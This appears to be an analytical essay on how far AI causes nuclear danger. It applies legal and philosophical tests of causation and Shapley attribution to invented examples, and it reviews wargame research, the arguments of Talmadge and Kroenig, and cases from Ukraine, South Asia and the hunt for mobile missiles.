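How much of the danger a wide definition of AI attributes to AI depends on why the weapon is dangerous. Chyba questions whether speed is the reason, since a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away already arrives in about 14 minutes. He cites the defence analyst Dean Wilkening, who argued that the weapon's ability to manoeuvre would hide its target until the last few minutes of flight. China might then be unable to tell whether an attack was aimed at its conventional or its nuclear forces, and might launch nuclear weapons before the vehicles landed. If Wilkening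 is right, the self-correcting guidance is a large part of the danger, and a wide definition would attribute that part to AI.

Suppose an attacker uses a language model to find a flaw in an early-warning network and write a program that exploits it. The language model is AI under both definitions. The program may be ordinary software that follows fixed rules, which would make it AI only under the wide definition, like many attack programs that people write by hand.

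But the most dangerous moment may come later, when the victim discovers the intruder. Chyba notes that the victim might not know whether the intruder meant to gather intelligence, weaken its conventional forces or disable its nuclear command before a first strike. A program written by hand would have created the same doubt. Under both definitions, the attack involved AI, but AI made a difference only if the attacker could not have broken in without it.

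## Tests for deciding whether a technology is a cause

One test of whether AI caused a network breach is whether the attacker could have broken in without it. People who call AI a cause of nuclear danger, or deny that it is one, may be using this test or a different one, because "cause" can refer to several roles.

| Role | Meaning | AI would have this role if, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | It started the trend | decision times began to shrink only when armed forces adopted AI |
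| Necessary condition | The effect can't happen without it | nobody could find mobile launchers without AI |
| Sufficient condition | It produces the effect by itself | AI would lead to war whatever else was true |
| Contributing cause | It completes a group of factors that produce the effect together | satellites and precise missiles made a first strike feasible only once AI joined them |
| Amplifier | It enlarges the effect of something else and has little effect alone | AI found few launchers by itself but made satellites far more useful |
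| Intervening variable | A deeper cause produces its effect through it | a government bent on conquest used AI to plan the attack |

These roles overlap. An amplifier is normally also a contributing cause, and an intervening variable may or may not be a necessary condition. No technology is sufficient for nuclear war, because someone must have nuclear weapons and a reason to use them.

### The but-for test

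Under the but-for test, X is a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of civil wrongs. The test appeals to lawyers because it shows whether an act made a difference.

The answer depends on how one describes Y. Suppose a false alarm from an AI warning system starts a war on a Tuesday between two countries that would have gone to war that Friday anyway. Without AI, they would still have gone to war that week, but not on Tuesday.

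A technology can also pass the test for a particular war while making war less likely in general. Suppose an old warning system would have given ten false alarms in a decade, and an AI system gives two. One of those two is an error the old system would not have made, and it starts a war. That war would not have happened without AI, even though AI removed most of the false alarms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts usually don't treat an act as the cause of a harm if the act lowered the chance of that harm, even when the harm would not have happened without it. "AI caused this war" can therefore be true when "AI makes nuclear war more likely" is false, and vice versa.

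### Two causes that would each be enough

The but-for test fails when two causes are present and either would have been enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders normally have 15 minutes to respond to a warning and need at least 10 to check it. Hypersonic missiles shorten the response time by six minutes. AI-paced combat, in which machines choose targets and issue orders faster than human staff can follow, shortens it by another seven, leaving two. Without AI the leaders would have nine minutes, and without the missiles they would have eight, so they would still have too little time in either case. By the but-for test, neither technology caused the shortage, even though there would have been no shortage if both were absent.

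Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of two causes was enough to produce it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when two wrongdoers cause a harm in this way, both are legally liable. Courts in effect set the but-for test aside in such cases.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes works better. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) uses the hypothetical example of experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because a well-placed sprinkler would have prevented the fire. But it was sufficient together with other conditions, including flammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler, and those conditions would not have been sufficient without it.

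Mackie named such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, the effect P happens if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

A is the short-circuit, X is the other conditions in its set, and Y is all the other ways the fire could have started. A is an INUS condition if neither A nor X is sufficient for the fire on its own.

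In the 15-minute example, two sets of conditions are each sufficient. One is hypersonic missiles and the leaders' need for ten minutes, and the other is AI-paced combat and the same need. Each technology is a necessary part of its own set. A program that schedules maintenance at the missile base is not part of either set, because both are sufficient without it.

Mackie's full account does not establish that each technology is a cause in such a case, because it also requires that no other sufficient set was present, and here one was. When two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at once, he thought, ordinary usage gives no clear answer about whether either bullet caused his death, and people are free to adopt a rule that counts both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes a legal rule of this kind, the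 NESS test, which Wright proposed in 1985. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Under this test, hypersonic missiles and AI both caused the shortage of time.

The result changes if one technology belongs to both sets. In Mackie's example, a cricketer who is both his team's wicket-keeper and a good batsman is injured during a match. His team loses because he can't bat and because his substitute drops a catch. Either would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury caused both, so without it the team would have won. Similarly, if the hypersonic missiles also needed AI to reach their targets, removing AI would restore all 15 minutes, and AI would pass even the but-for test. A general-purpose technology is more likely than a single weapon to belong to both sets.

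### "It would have happened anyway"

A technology can be a cause even if another would soon have had the same effect, though some people deny this in the case of AI. Mackie considers two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other gang members if they had not committed the crime. He concludes that Smith and Jones still caused it. Similarly, if AI actually cut the time for a decision, it was a cause of the cut, even if better radar links would have done the same a year later.

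However, a government considering a ban on AI would care more about the but-for answer, because a ban would achieve little if other technologies took AI's place. Similarly, arresting Smith and Jones beforehand would only have brought out their replacements. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes counterfactual tests, which are used to answer "what if?", from accounts based on sufficient sets, which are used to answer "why does it happen?"

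People also look for a cause against a background that they hold fixed, which Mackie calls the causal field. If a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation, the radiation may explain why he has it now and did not before, but it can't explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not.

People may disagree about AI partly because they use different causal fields. When Johnson wrote about a trend over decades, he treated AI as one late addition among many. In his story of a single crisis, he treated satellites, missiles and rivalry as background, which left AI as the explanation for the war.

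### Dividing up a joint effect

Knowing that two technologies are both causes doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose a country wants to locate its rival's mobile missile launchers, and its chance of success depends as follows on whether it has AI and new sensors. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about real launchers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Without new sensors** | 5% | 10% |
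| **With new sensors** | 20% | 60% |

The two technologies together raise the chance from 5% to 60%, or by 55 percentage points. If AI comes first, it raises the chance from 5% to 10%, which is 5 points, and the sensors add the other 50. If the sensors come first, they add 15 points, and AI then raises the chance from 20% to 60%, which is 40 points. AI's contribution is eight times as large when it comes second.

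The difference is due to the interaction between AI and the sensors. AI alone adds 5 points and the sensors alone add 15, for a total of 20. The remaining 35 points appear only when the country has both, perhaps because the sensors produce more pictures than people can search, and without the sensors AI has too few pictures to search.

One solution is to average each technology's contribution over the possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to define what each player could expect to receive from a cooperative game. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, describe adding players to the group one at a time, in random order, and averaging what each player adds on joining. AI's average is (5 + 40) ÷ 2, or 22.5 points, and the sensors' average is (15 + 50) ÷ 2, or 32.5.

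| Method | AI | Sensors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each one first | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Count each one last | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Average both orders | 22.5 | 32.5 | 55 |

Only the average adds up to the actual rise of 55 points. Epidemiologists face the same problem when several risk factors lead to a disease. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, discuss a measure of how much disease would disappear if one removed a risk factor after removing others, so a factor's share depends on the order of removal. *Global Disease Burden Attributable to Ambient Air Pollution* used Shapley averaging for this reason when it divided the change in deaths between 1990 and 2020 among population growth, ageing, baseline mortality and pollution levels.

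### Why no share is the true one

The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the total, but it depends on a choice about what counts as fair. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists the rules it must satisfy, including that the shares add up to the whole and that relabelling the players doesn't change what they get (symmetry). For two technologies, it splits the interaction evenly, so each gets 17.5 of the 35 points. Nothing about the launchers or the satellites makes an even split correct, because neither technology produced any of those 35 points without the other.

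*The causal pie model* retells an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman that shows why shares of responsibility need not add up to 100%. The lights in a house need bulbs, wires, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the shares add up to 500%.

The shares also depend on how one groups the technologies. Suppose the "new sensors" are really radar satellites and drones, and that neither is any use without the other. The three technologies can then be added in six possible orders. AI comes last in two of them, adding 40 points, and adds only 5 in the other four, so its average falls from 22.5 points to about 16.7, although the chance of finding a launcher has not changed. How large a part of the danger AI appears to be can therefore depend on how finely someone divides up the other technologies.

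Even the size of the interaction depends on whether the analyst expects the separate effects to add or to multiply. AI alone doubles the chance of success and the sensors alone quadruple it, so an analyst who multiplied the effects would have predicted 40% for the two together. That would leave 20 percentage points to explain, instead of the 35 left by adding them.

A narrower question can still have a definite answer. The relevant figure is 40 points for a country that already has the sensors and is deciding whether to add AI, and 5 points for a country that has neither and expects never to get the sensors.

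### Which tests analysts use

Johnson applies a but-for test without naming it when he writes that the older trends "would have likely occurred" with or without AI. His phrase "force multiplier" describes an interaction. His claim that AI does little in isolation corresponds to the 5 points in the invented figures, and it is compatible with AI adding 40 points to what sensors can do.

Other analysts attribute the danger to a group of technologies. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, the roundtable that Trinkunas and Lin introduce, describes a growing risk of nuclear war as the "net result" of several developments, including AI decision aids that produce false information. Like reporting the whole 55 points, this avoids an arbitrary division, but a technology that contributed nothing could be included unnoticed.

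Some political scientists use explicitly causal terms. Talmadge's *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), for example, treats technology as an intervening variable that is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. Mackie's sets, the NESS test and the Shapley value come from philosophy, law and game theory. Applying them to AI and nuclear weapons can make claims like Johnson's more exact, but it does not describe how he reached them.

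### Isolating one technology by experiment

None of these tests can supply the facts needed to apply it. To use the but-for test, an analyst has to know what would have happened without the technology, which no one can observe. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have responded differently because the jet had a crew, but the jet was also its second loss in two months, and Russian leaders may have been losing patience.

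Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an experiment around this kind of case. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) points out that an ordinary wargame can't isolate the effect of a technology, because the organisers usually give all players the same information, or change it between rounds or between games held at different times. He therefore ran parallel games that were identical except for one detail.

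His 28 participants all had military experience. He assigned them at random to seven teams, which played American military planners and had 30 minutes to write a response to a crisis. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, is in a territorial dispute with an American ally and shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

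None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. The teams' discussions suggest why. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". The other teams talked about American deaths and the need to weaken Katunia's forces, and two of them sent troops across the border to recover the bodies. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but they thought they could show resolve without a strike.

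Seven games are too few for statistical inference, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. But if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have put all three on the crewed side only one time in 35. He also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued or captured.

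The survey matters because the wargames changed several things at once. A Predator has no crew, but it also costs about $4 million, compared with $17 million for an MC-12, and players regarded it as nearly disposable. Nobody could separate the effect of using a drone from the effect of four deaths in the games. The survey partly separated them, since officers still distinguished between the aircraft when the pilot survived.

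The experiment has other limits. The players were American and had no live opponent, and people may take more risks when nobody can really die. A human pilot flew the Predator remotely, so the experiment is about drones, not AI, and the crisis was not nuclear.

The method could be extended to AI, for instance by giving an AI adviser to half the teams. But this comparison would measure AI's effect only under the scenario's conditions. With the invented launcher figures, an experimenter who gave every team the new sensors would find that AI added 40 points, but not that it added only 5 without the sensors. Measuring the interaction requires four groups: one with neither technology, one with only AI, one with only the sensors, and one with both.

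### More incidents, less escalation

A single experiment can also miss effects at other stages of a conflict. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) uses wargames, surveys and cases of American and Israeli drone operations to argue that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. In the 2022 article, he reported that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation, and that another of his wargames supported this.

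The total effect of drones on escalation depends on how they change both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one would escalate, the number of escalations would rise by half. An experiment that began after a drone had been shot down would detect only the halving. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says it is an open question what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

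### Comparing more than one technology

In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) criticises research that compares a single "new" technology with "traditional" forces. Such studies can't show how a drone strike ranks against a cyberattack, for example, and they treat traditional force as uniform. The criticism also applies to his own wargames, which compared one kind of drone with one kind of crewed aircraft.

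He proposes instead ranking the means of force by how physically present and visible they are. He surveyed foreign policy experts from several countries and used their answers to build an escalation ladder, on which more physically present and more visible actions rank higher. This puts old and new technologies on the same scale, so an analyst doesn't have to decide which ones count as emerging.

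AI would not have its own rung on such a ladder. A cyberattack is no more visible when a language model wrote the code, and a bomber can be seen just as easily whether a general or an AI adviser suggested sending it. The ladder is therefore useful for comparing how provocative actions look from outside, but it can't be used to detect AI's influence on the decision to take them.

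## Whether political rivalry matters more than technology

A third answer is that political rivalry is the main cause of nuclear danger, rather than AI or other new technologies. States threaten and attack each other over territory, alliances and status, and technology gives them the means. If so, comparing AI's contribution with that of satellites or hypersonic missiles addresses only the smaller part of the problem.

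### Talmadge's Cold War cases

Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, tested this view against history in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*. She asked whether new technology leads to escalation that states would otherwise have avoided, or only helps leaders who have other reasons to escalate. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. If technology drives escalation, the weapon should come before the aggressive plan, whereas if politics does, leaders should want to escalate first and then look for weapons that would let them.

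Her framework covers several types of escalation. Vertical escalation makes a war more intense, and horizontal escalation spreads it to new fronts. Leaders can do either deliberately. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side does something it doesn't expect the other to see as escalatory. The policy website South Asian Voices wrote in a 2019 review of the article that Talmadge pays particular attention to technology's role in inadvertent escalation, especially when it makes striking first look advantageous.

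*Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020) discusses a study of three cases concerning nuclear weapons, precision targeting, and attacks on an enemy's command and control. In that study, these technologies rarely created incentives to escalate on their own. They resulted from choices by political and military leaders, and they could speed up escalation when leaders already had other reasons for it.

The nuclear case is MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954. It relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional Soviet attack with a huge nuclear one. The technology needed to carry out the threat was still rudimentary. As it improved and the plan became feasible, policymakers grew more cautious about escalation. In Talmadge's words, "technologies and intentional escalatory threats moved in opposite directions". If better weapons had been driving the threats, the threats should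 have grown as the weapons improved.

This is good evidence against the simplest technological explanation, but technology still had a role. NATO could not have made the threat without nuclear weapons. Its later caution, which grew even as its own technology advanced, may also have had a technological cause. During the same years the Soviet Union built missiles that could reach the United States, which made massive retaliation far more dangerous for the country threatening it.

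Talmadge concludes that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades without a nuclear war, so political rivalry isn't sufficient either, and her conclusion doesn't by itself show that politics matters more. Her stronger claim is that technology is seldom the "primary driver of otherwise avoidable escalation", which depends on whether her three cases are representative. The superpowers never fought each other openly, so Cold War history contains more evidence about their plans and threats than about how they would have behaved in a war.

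Sechser, Narang and Talmadge, in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability*, give older examples of technologies that fell short of expectations. Many people expected poison gas to transform warfare in the First World War, but it was less practical than explosives and easier to counter. Firearms had little effect on military power until armies worked out how to use them. However, they accept that ballistic missiles may have reduced stability by shortening decision times.

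Grauer praised the journal issue that included Talmadge's article but objected that its contributors mostly examined technologies one at a time. Armies are likely to use new technologies together. With the invented launcher figures, for example, someone who studied AI alone would miss most of its effect.

### Kroenig's argument

Matthew Kroenig, also at Georgetown, criticizes analysts in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) for imagining two identical states with new weapons and rarely naming real countries. The model of countries A and B takes this approach.

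Kroenig first disputes the "use it or lose it" idea that a state fearing a disarming strike must fire its nuclear weapons or lose them. He calls this a false dilemma because states have many other options in a crisis, all less risky and less damaging than starting a nuclear war.

The model can represent his point. Suppose that country A can wait, strike or hide its missiles, and that hiding them would leave it with −0.1 instead of −0.5 if B attacked. Hiding is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.1), or 1 − 1.1*p*, where *p* is the chance that B attacks. Striking is still worth (1 − *p*) × 0.5. A now prefers hiding to striking as long as *p* is below about 0.83. Without the option to hide, A preferred waiting to striking only if *p* was below 0.5.

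But the third option works only if B can't find the hidden missiles. AI that located them would push the value of hiding back towards −0.5 and return A to something like the original dilemma. Kroenig is right that the dilemma is usually false, but AI could make it real more often.

Second, Kroenig objects to the Cold War assumption that equal nuclear forces are safest. Many scholars now explain war as a failure of bargaining. If two states agreed about who would win, they could usually settle on terms that reflected the likely result and avoid the losses of war. Evenly matched states find it harder to agree about who would win, so Kroenig suggests that obvious nuclear superiority may be more stable than parity.

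In his own account, technology rarely changes what a state wants. Bakers and arsonists both use fire, he writes, but for very different ends. He considers the United States and its allies status quo powers, which benefit from the existing international order and want to keep it. He considers Russia and China revisionist powers, which want to change it. He therefore expects new technology to reinforce stability when the first group has it and threaten stability when the second does.

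In Kroenig's scenario, new weapons make Russia or China believe that it can seize a neighbour's territory before anyone can respond. It attacks, and the United States comes to the victim's defence. One side uses a few nuclear weapons to make the other back down, but the other retaliates. The new weapons don't have to threaten anyone's nuclear forces. Cheap drones could be enough if they changed the military balance around Taiwan. This makes the threat from technology broader than most analysts had assumed, even though Kroenig blames politics for it.

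Kroenig's policy conclusions follow from the sorting. He wants the leading democracies to invest more in new military technology, keep their second-strike forces and use export controls to deny the technology to Russia and China. If technology itself were the problem, governments should keep it from spreading to anyone. He would also negotiate arms control mainly to preserve the current distribution of power.

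### Who counts as a revisionist

Much of Kroenig's result comes from how he sorts states into those that defend the American-led order and those that do not. He sometimes uses "stability" to mean the survival of that order, which makes technology held by its defenders stabilising almost by definition. But he also uses it to mean the absence of reasons to use nuclear weapons. In that sense the claim needs evidence, because a state can feel threatened even by a rival that is content with the world as it is.

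As evidence, Kroenig cites a data set on international crises in which Moscow initiated 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He also notes that when the United States had overwhelming military superiority after the Cold War, it did not attack a nuclear-armed great power or its allies.

Kroenig lists Cuba as one of the Soviet challenges. Khrushchev seems to have sent missiles there partly because he feared an American first strike, so the crisis can count as evidence of Soviet ambition or of Soviet fear. If fear was part of the cause, American strength contributed to the crisis. Gavin notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the United States pursued both nuclear stability and coercion during the Cold War, even though the two aims conflicted. A rival could not easily tell which aim a new American weapon served.

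Kroenig finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" the United States or its allies using new technology to attack Russia or China. But in the model, A's decision depends on its estimate of what B will do, and that estimate can be wrong. He also accepts that status quo powers might use force against regional revisionists such as Iran and North Korea, and North Korea has nuclear weapons.

Technology remains a cause even under Kroenig's sorting of states. He expects Russia or China to be more tempted to attack if either gains a new military advantage, and says that greater power can lead to greater ambition. If a state wanted territory for decades but attacked only once drones made success likely, both the ambition and the drones were necessary for the attack. Kroenig also acknowledges that new technology can make the balance of power harder to judge. In bargaining theory, this makes war more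 likely regardless of which state is revisionist.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came soon after Kroenig's article and fits much of its argument. He had warned that Russia might attack a neighbour if Putin merely believed that new technology had made an attack easier. The political aim was older than the technology, since Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

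Favaro and Williams (2023), in *False Sense of Supremacy*, argue that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident before it invaded Ukraine and then largely failed to bring it victories, so Moscow came to rely more on nuclear threats. They attribute the risk of escalation more to the technologies' effect on leaders' expectations than to the weapons themselves. This supports Kroenig less than it seems to, because if Putin would not have invaded without that confidence, technology helped to cause the war even though it disappointed him. Nobody outside the Kremlin can check whether he would have invaded anyway, and Russia's leaders had other reasons for optimism, such as a low opinion of Ukrainian resistance.

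Trinkunas and Lin, in *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, suggest that the stability–instability paradox may explain why the new weapons used in the war in Ukraine have not led to nuclear escalation. According to the paradox, mutual fear of nuclear war makes nuclear use unlikely but leaves states freer to hurt each other by other means. Russia could invade, and the West could openly send Ukraine precision weapons, because each expected the other to stop short of nuclear war. Ukraine used sea drones to neutralise much of Russia's Black Sea fleet and long-range drones to bomb Russian oil facilities.

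Putin placed his nuclear forces on special alert early in the war in Ukraine, and in autumn 2022 the Biden administration seriously feared that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon. At the time, Ukraine's army was driving Russian forces back with Western weapons. Kroenig would say those weapons were in the right hands, but their success appears to have increased the nuclear danger for a while. He could reply that the danger still began with Russia's decision to invade.

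Technology may also have helped to prevent overreaction to Russia's nuclear threats. Satellite images can show whether a country has moved its nuclear forces after threatening to use them, and The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* recommends using such images to check Russian threats. But Kunertova and Herzog (2024), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, conclude that drones, hypersonic missiles and publicly available intelligence did not remove uncertainty in Ukraine.

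The war is a limited test of either theory. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not destroy Russia's arsenal, so Russia was under little pressure to use its weapons before losing them. American and Russian forces did not fight each other, so the war did not test the last steps of Kroenig's path. One war without nuclear use is also weak evidence about a small risk. If new technology had doubled the chance of nuclear use from 5 to 10 per cent, the war would still have had a 90 per cent chance of staying conventional.

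### South Asia

Kroenig's categories are hard to apply to India and Pakistan. Pakistan wants to change who controls Kashmir, but in 2019 India also changed the status quo by revoking the special status of the part it governs. Talmadge's question about the order of events is more useful here.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year Pakistan sent forces across the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil, and the two fought a limited war. South Asian Voices considers this evidence for Talmadge's argument, because Pakistan's operational plan and its political goals, such as drawing international attention to Kashmir, both predated the tests. However, the plan's age could also support the opposite conclusion, because Pakistan carried it out only after the tests, as one would expect if nuclear weapons made the operation look safer.

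The Balakot crisis of February 2019 is a clearer example. India bombed a target inside Pakistan to punish the country for its alleged role in an attack on Indian security forces. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later regretted that India had lacked the French Rafale fighter in the air battle that followed. India had escalated without better aircraft, and the crisis made it want them more.

By May 2025 India had the Rafale, as well as Russian S-400 air defences. After gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire. As in 2019, the immediate cause was political and neither side used nuclear weapons. But India struck more widely this time, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from greater resolve and how much from better weapons.

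South Asian Voices also argues that Talmadge's Cold War cases don't entirely fit the region, because India and Pakistan share a border, often skirmish along it and deeply mistrust each other. A missile from one would reach the other in far less than the half-hour it would have taken to travel between the superpowers. If a new technology shortened leaders' warning time by two minutes, they would lose a fifteenth of a 30-minute warning but a third of a six-minute one.

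The imbalance between the two countries adds to the problem. Pakistan, the weaker side, might fear that Indian air defences and missile submarines would let India strike first and survive retaliation. India might fear that Pakistan would fire its short-range nuclear weapons early in a war, and be tempted to attack Pakistan's leaders first. South Asian Voices still describes politics and strategy as the likely main sources of escalation, but gives technology a more independent role than Talmadge does.

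### What each side means by deterrence

Countries can also differ in how they think deterrence works, whatever their political aims. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI's effect depends on the strategic assumptions of the state using it, and takes Russia as her example.

Western deterrence centres on the threat of a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining", and can include acting first to limit what an opponent does. The concept covers conventional strikes, information campaigns and diplomacy as well as nuclear weapons, and continues in peacetime. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also emphasises keeping the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

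Suppose Russia moves nuclear-capable missiles to warn NATO against sending troops to a neighbouring country. A Russian officer might see this as restraint. An American system whose designers assumed that such movements normally precede an attack could report that an attack was likely. The software would be working as designed, but it would raise the American estimate of *p* because the designers' assumption about Russian behaviour was wrong.

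People make the same mistake without AI. Zatsepina cites the common Western belief that Russia's smaller nuclear weapons exploit a gap in the American arsenal, leaving Washington to choose between surrender and a much larger strike. Specialists have found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. AI would amplify this existing misunderstanding by applying it faster and less visibly. Russian military thinkers also favour "reflexive control", shaping an opponent's information so that he chooses what Russia wants. An AI adviser that relied on such information would be another target.

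Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. But it reveals a gap in Kroenig's account, because denying technology to Russia would not correct an American system that misread Russian signals. Horowitz claims that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI. On this view too, AI's effect depends on the state using it, though on that state's security rather than its doctrine.

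### When technology shapes the decision

Talmadge's argument applies well to missiles, which leaders use to carry out a decision to escalate. A warning system or an AI adviser affects leaders before they decide. If a president orders a strike because software indicates that an attack is imminent, the intention to escalate came partly from the software. The software's warning would then be the earlier cause, and the political decision would be the intervening variable.

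The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) expects strategic, legal, moral and emotional factors to outweigh new technology in many nuclear decisions. That is plausible, but these factors are not independent of technology, because a machine that changes what leaders believe about an enemy can also change how frightened they are.

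In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He made the distinction to show that preventing accidents is not enough, and that governments must also constrain the decisions that accidents can trigger. An AI adviser that influences those decisions is part of the problem he described, even if a human gives the order.

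Cold War cases can still help. Bennett, in a chapter on the study of nuclear risk, points out that historians can trace how nuclear use nearly happened, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis, although they can't study failures of systems that don't yet exist. Of Talmadge's three technologies, attacks on command and control are the closest to AI advice because they affect what leaders know. But these attacks mostly cut off information, whereas an AI adviser supplies it.

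The Soviet warning program VRYAN is a better precedent. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike before they adopted it, as Talmadge's theory predicts, but the technology also changed the politics by adding to that fear. Because VRYAN was a single program, historians can at least look for the point at which this happened. That point would be much harder to find if officials throughout a government used AI every day to summarise intelligence about a rival.

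## AI as an amplifier of surveillance and cyberattack

AI can contribute to photographing or destroying a missile launcher only by helping satellites, drones and missiles do it, so the search for hidden nuclear forces is a good test of whether AI is an amplifier. Cyberattack is another, because people were breaking into military networks long before language models could help them.

### The hunt before modern AI

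Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, concluded that American intelligence had tracked missiles on submarines and trucks with "important and under-appreciated success" during and after the Cold War. Most analysts had long assumed that such missiles were very hard to find. According to Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, the tools they describe included underwater microphones, sonar towed behind ships, intercepted radio signals and, later, satellites and drones. He expected critics to object to how often Long and Green write "likely" or "could have" about what these tools achieved.

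Anti-submarine forces gained an advantage over Soviet submarines during the Cold War and then lost much of it, both without modern AI. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in 2026 that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which made them easier to follow. A Naval War College history calls 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of anti-submarine warfare and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity", by which time Soviet submarines had become much quieter.

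The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the advantage is now returning. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a summary of their research, they argue that accurate missiles have made silos vulnerable and that better sensors are doing the same to mobile forces. They calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), Press puts the typical miss distance of American ballistic missiles at 183 metres in the mid-1980s and about 60 metres now, counting the benefit of the new fuze that Johnson cited.

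Planners used to aim no more than two warheads at a silo, because the explosion of one could destroy or deflect the next. Greater accuracy reduces this problem, so they can now aim three or more. Press estimates that even two warheads from land-based American missiles would have about a 96 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo, compared with 79 per cent in 1985. An attack on 200 silos would therefore leave an average of 8 intact, down from 42.

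Greater accuracy also permits smaller warheads. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker destroy the same silo with an eighth of the yield. Press counts two such halvings since 1985, which would permit a sixty-fourth of the yield, although a fall in miss distance from 183 to 60 metres would permit only about a twenty-eighth. Small warheads that explode in the air would produce little fallout, and leaders might find a strike more acceptable if it killed fewer civilians.

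Sensors improved over the same period. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones that can watch one place for hours, and ground sensors that can detect a passing vehicle. Lieber and Press list AI among several advances that amplify the effects of accuracy and sensing.

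Their evidence is stronger for silos than for hidden forces. They modelled how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads, but Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that, in a footnote, they acknowledge the results don't apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Secrecy also forced them to rely on Cold War data for submarines. Ludvik concludes that their evidence shows how vulnerable submarines once were, and could become, but not how vulnerable submarines are today.

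### From a photograph to a strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon and strike before it moves. If any step fails, the launcher survives, so AI's effect depends on which step is most likely to fail. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) attributes the survival of retaliatory forces largely to the difficulty of tracking them for long enough.

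Detection depends almost entirely on sensors. Satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, but radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Drones can circle outside a country's airspace, and ground sensors can pick up a vehicle's sound or vibration. AI can suggest where to look, but it can't find a launcher in a place that no sensor covers.

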